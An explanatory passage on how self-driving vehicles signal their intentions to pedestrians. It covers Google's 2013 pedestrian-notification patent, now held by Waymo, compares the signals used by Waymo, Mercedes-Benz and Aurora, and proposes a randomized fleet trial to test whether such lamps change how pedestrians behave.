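Google planned something closer to a "giving way" signal more than a decade ago. It applied for the patent *Pedestrian notifications* (2015) in December 2013, and its self-driving car company, Waymo, now owns it. The patent's abstract sets out a sequence:

1. The car's sensors detect a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross.
2. The computer decides how to respond, for example by slowing down, yielding or stopping.
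3. The car tells the pedestrian what it is doing or is going to do.

The order matters because the car announces a decision it has already made, so the notification is a status message. The car could deliver it with a physical signalling device, an electronic sign, lights or a loudspeaker. A patent only has to describe an invention and need not show that pedestrians understand it. The record lists this patent as active until September 2032, so other manufacturers should check its claims before copying the sequence.

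Waymo has since used the display on its cars' roof domes to show that a car is yielding to a pedestrian. The next table compares this and other signals with what a driver would have done.

| Signal | What it conveys | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, lights or speaker in Google's patent | What the car is doing or will do | A wave, a nod or a call through the window |
| Waymo's roof display | The car is yielding | A wave or nod that offers priority |
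| Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps | The system is driving | Nothing, but they warn people not to rely on the look of the person inside |
| Aurora's amber beacons | A lorry has stopped | The driver setting out triangles or flares |

Only the first two could show a pedestrian in a shared space who is going first. Pedestrians can see a roof display over other people, but someone close to the car has to look up at it and away from the wheels, which show whether the car is moving.

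Zoox, another robotaxi company, builds vehicles without a driver's seat. According to NHTSA (2026), they run on American public roads under an exemption. The agency expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated its standards. Makers could then put more vehicles of this kind on the road without having to add any signal for pedestrians.

Fleets in service could supply evidence that laboratories cannot. Because the American lamps would be optional, an operator could fit them to a randomly chosen half of its cars and run all of them on the same streets. Cameras could record how often and how soon people step out in front of cars with and without the lamps, and how often each group of cars has to brake hard. Comparing one company's lit cars with another's unlit ones would be much less informative, since the fleets would also drive differently. The operator would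 need to run the comparison for months, in neighbourhoods where the same pedestrians meet the cars every day, to find out whether people learn to exploit them.
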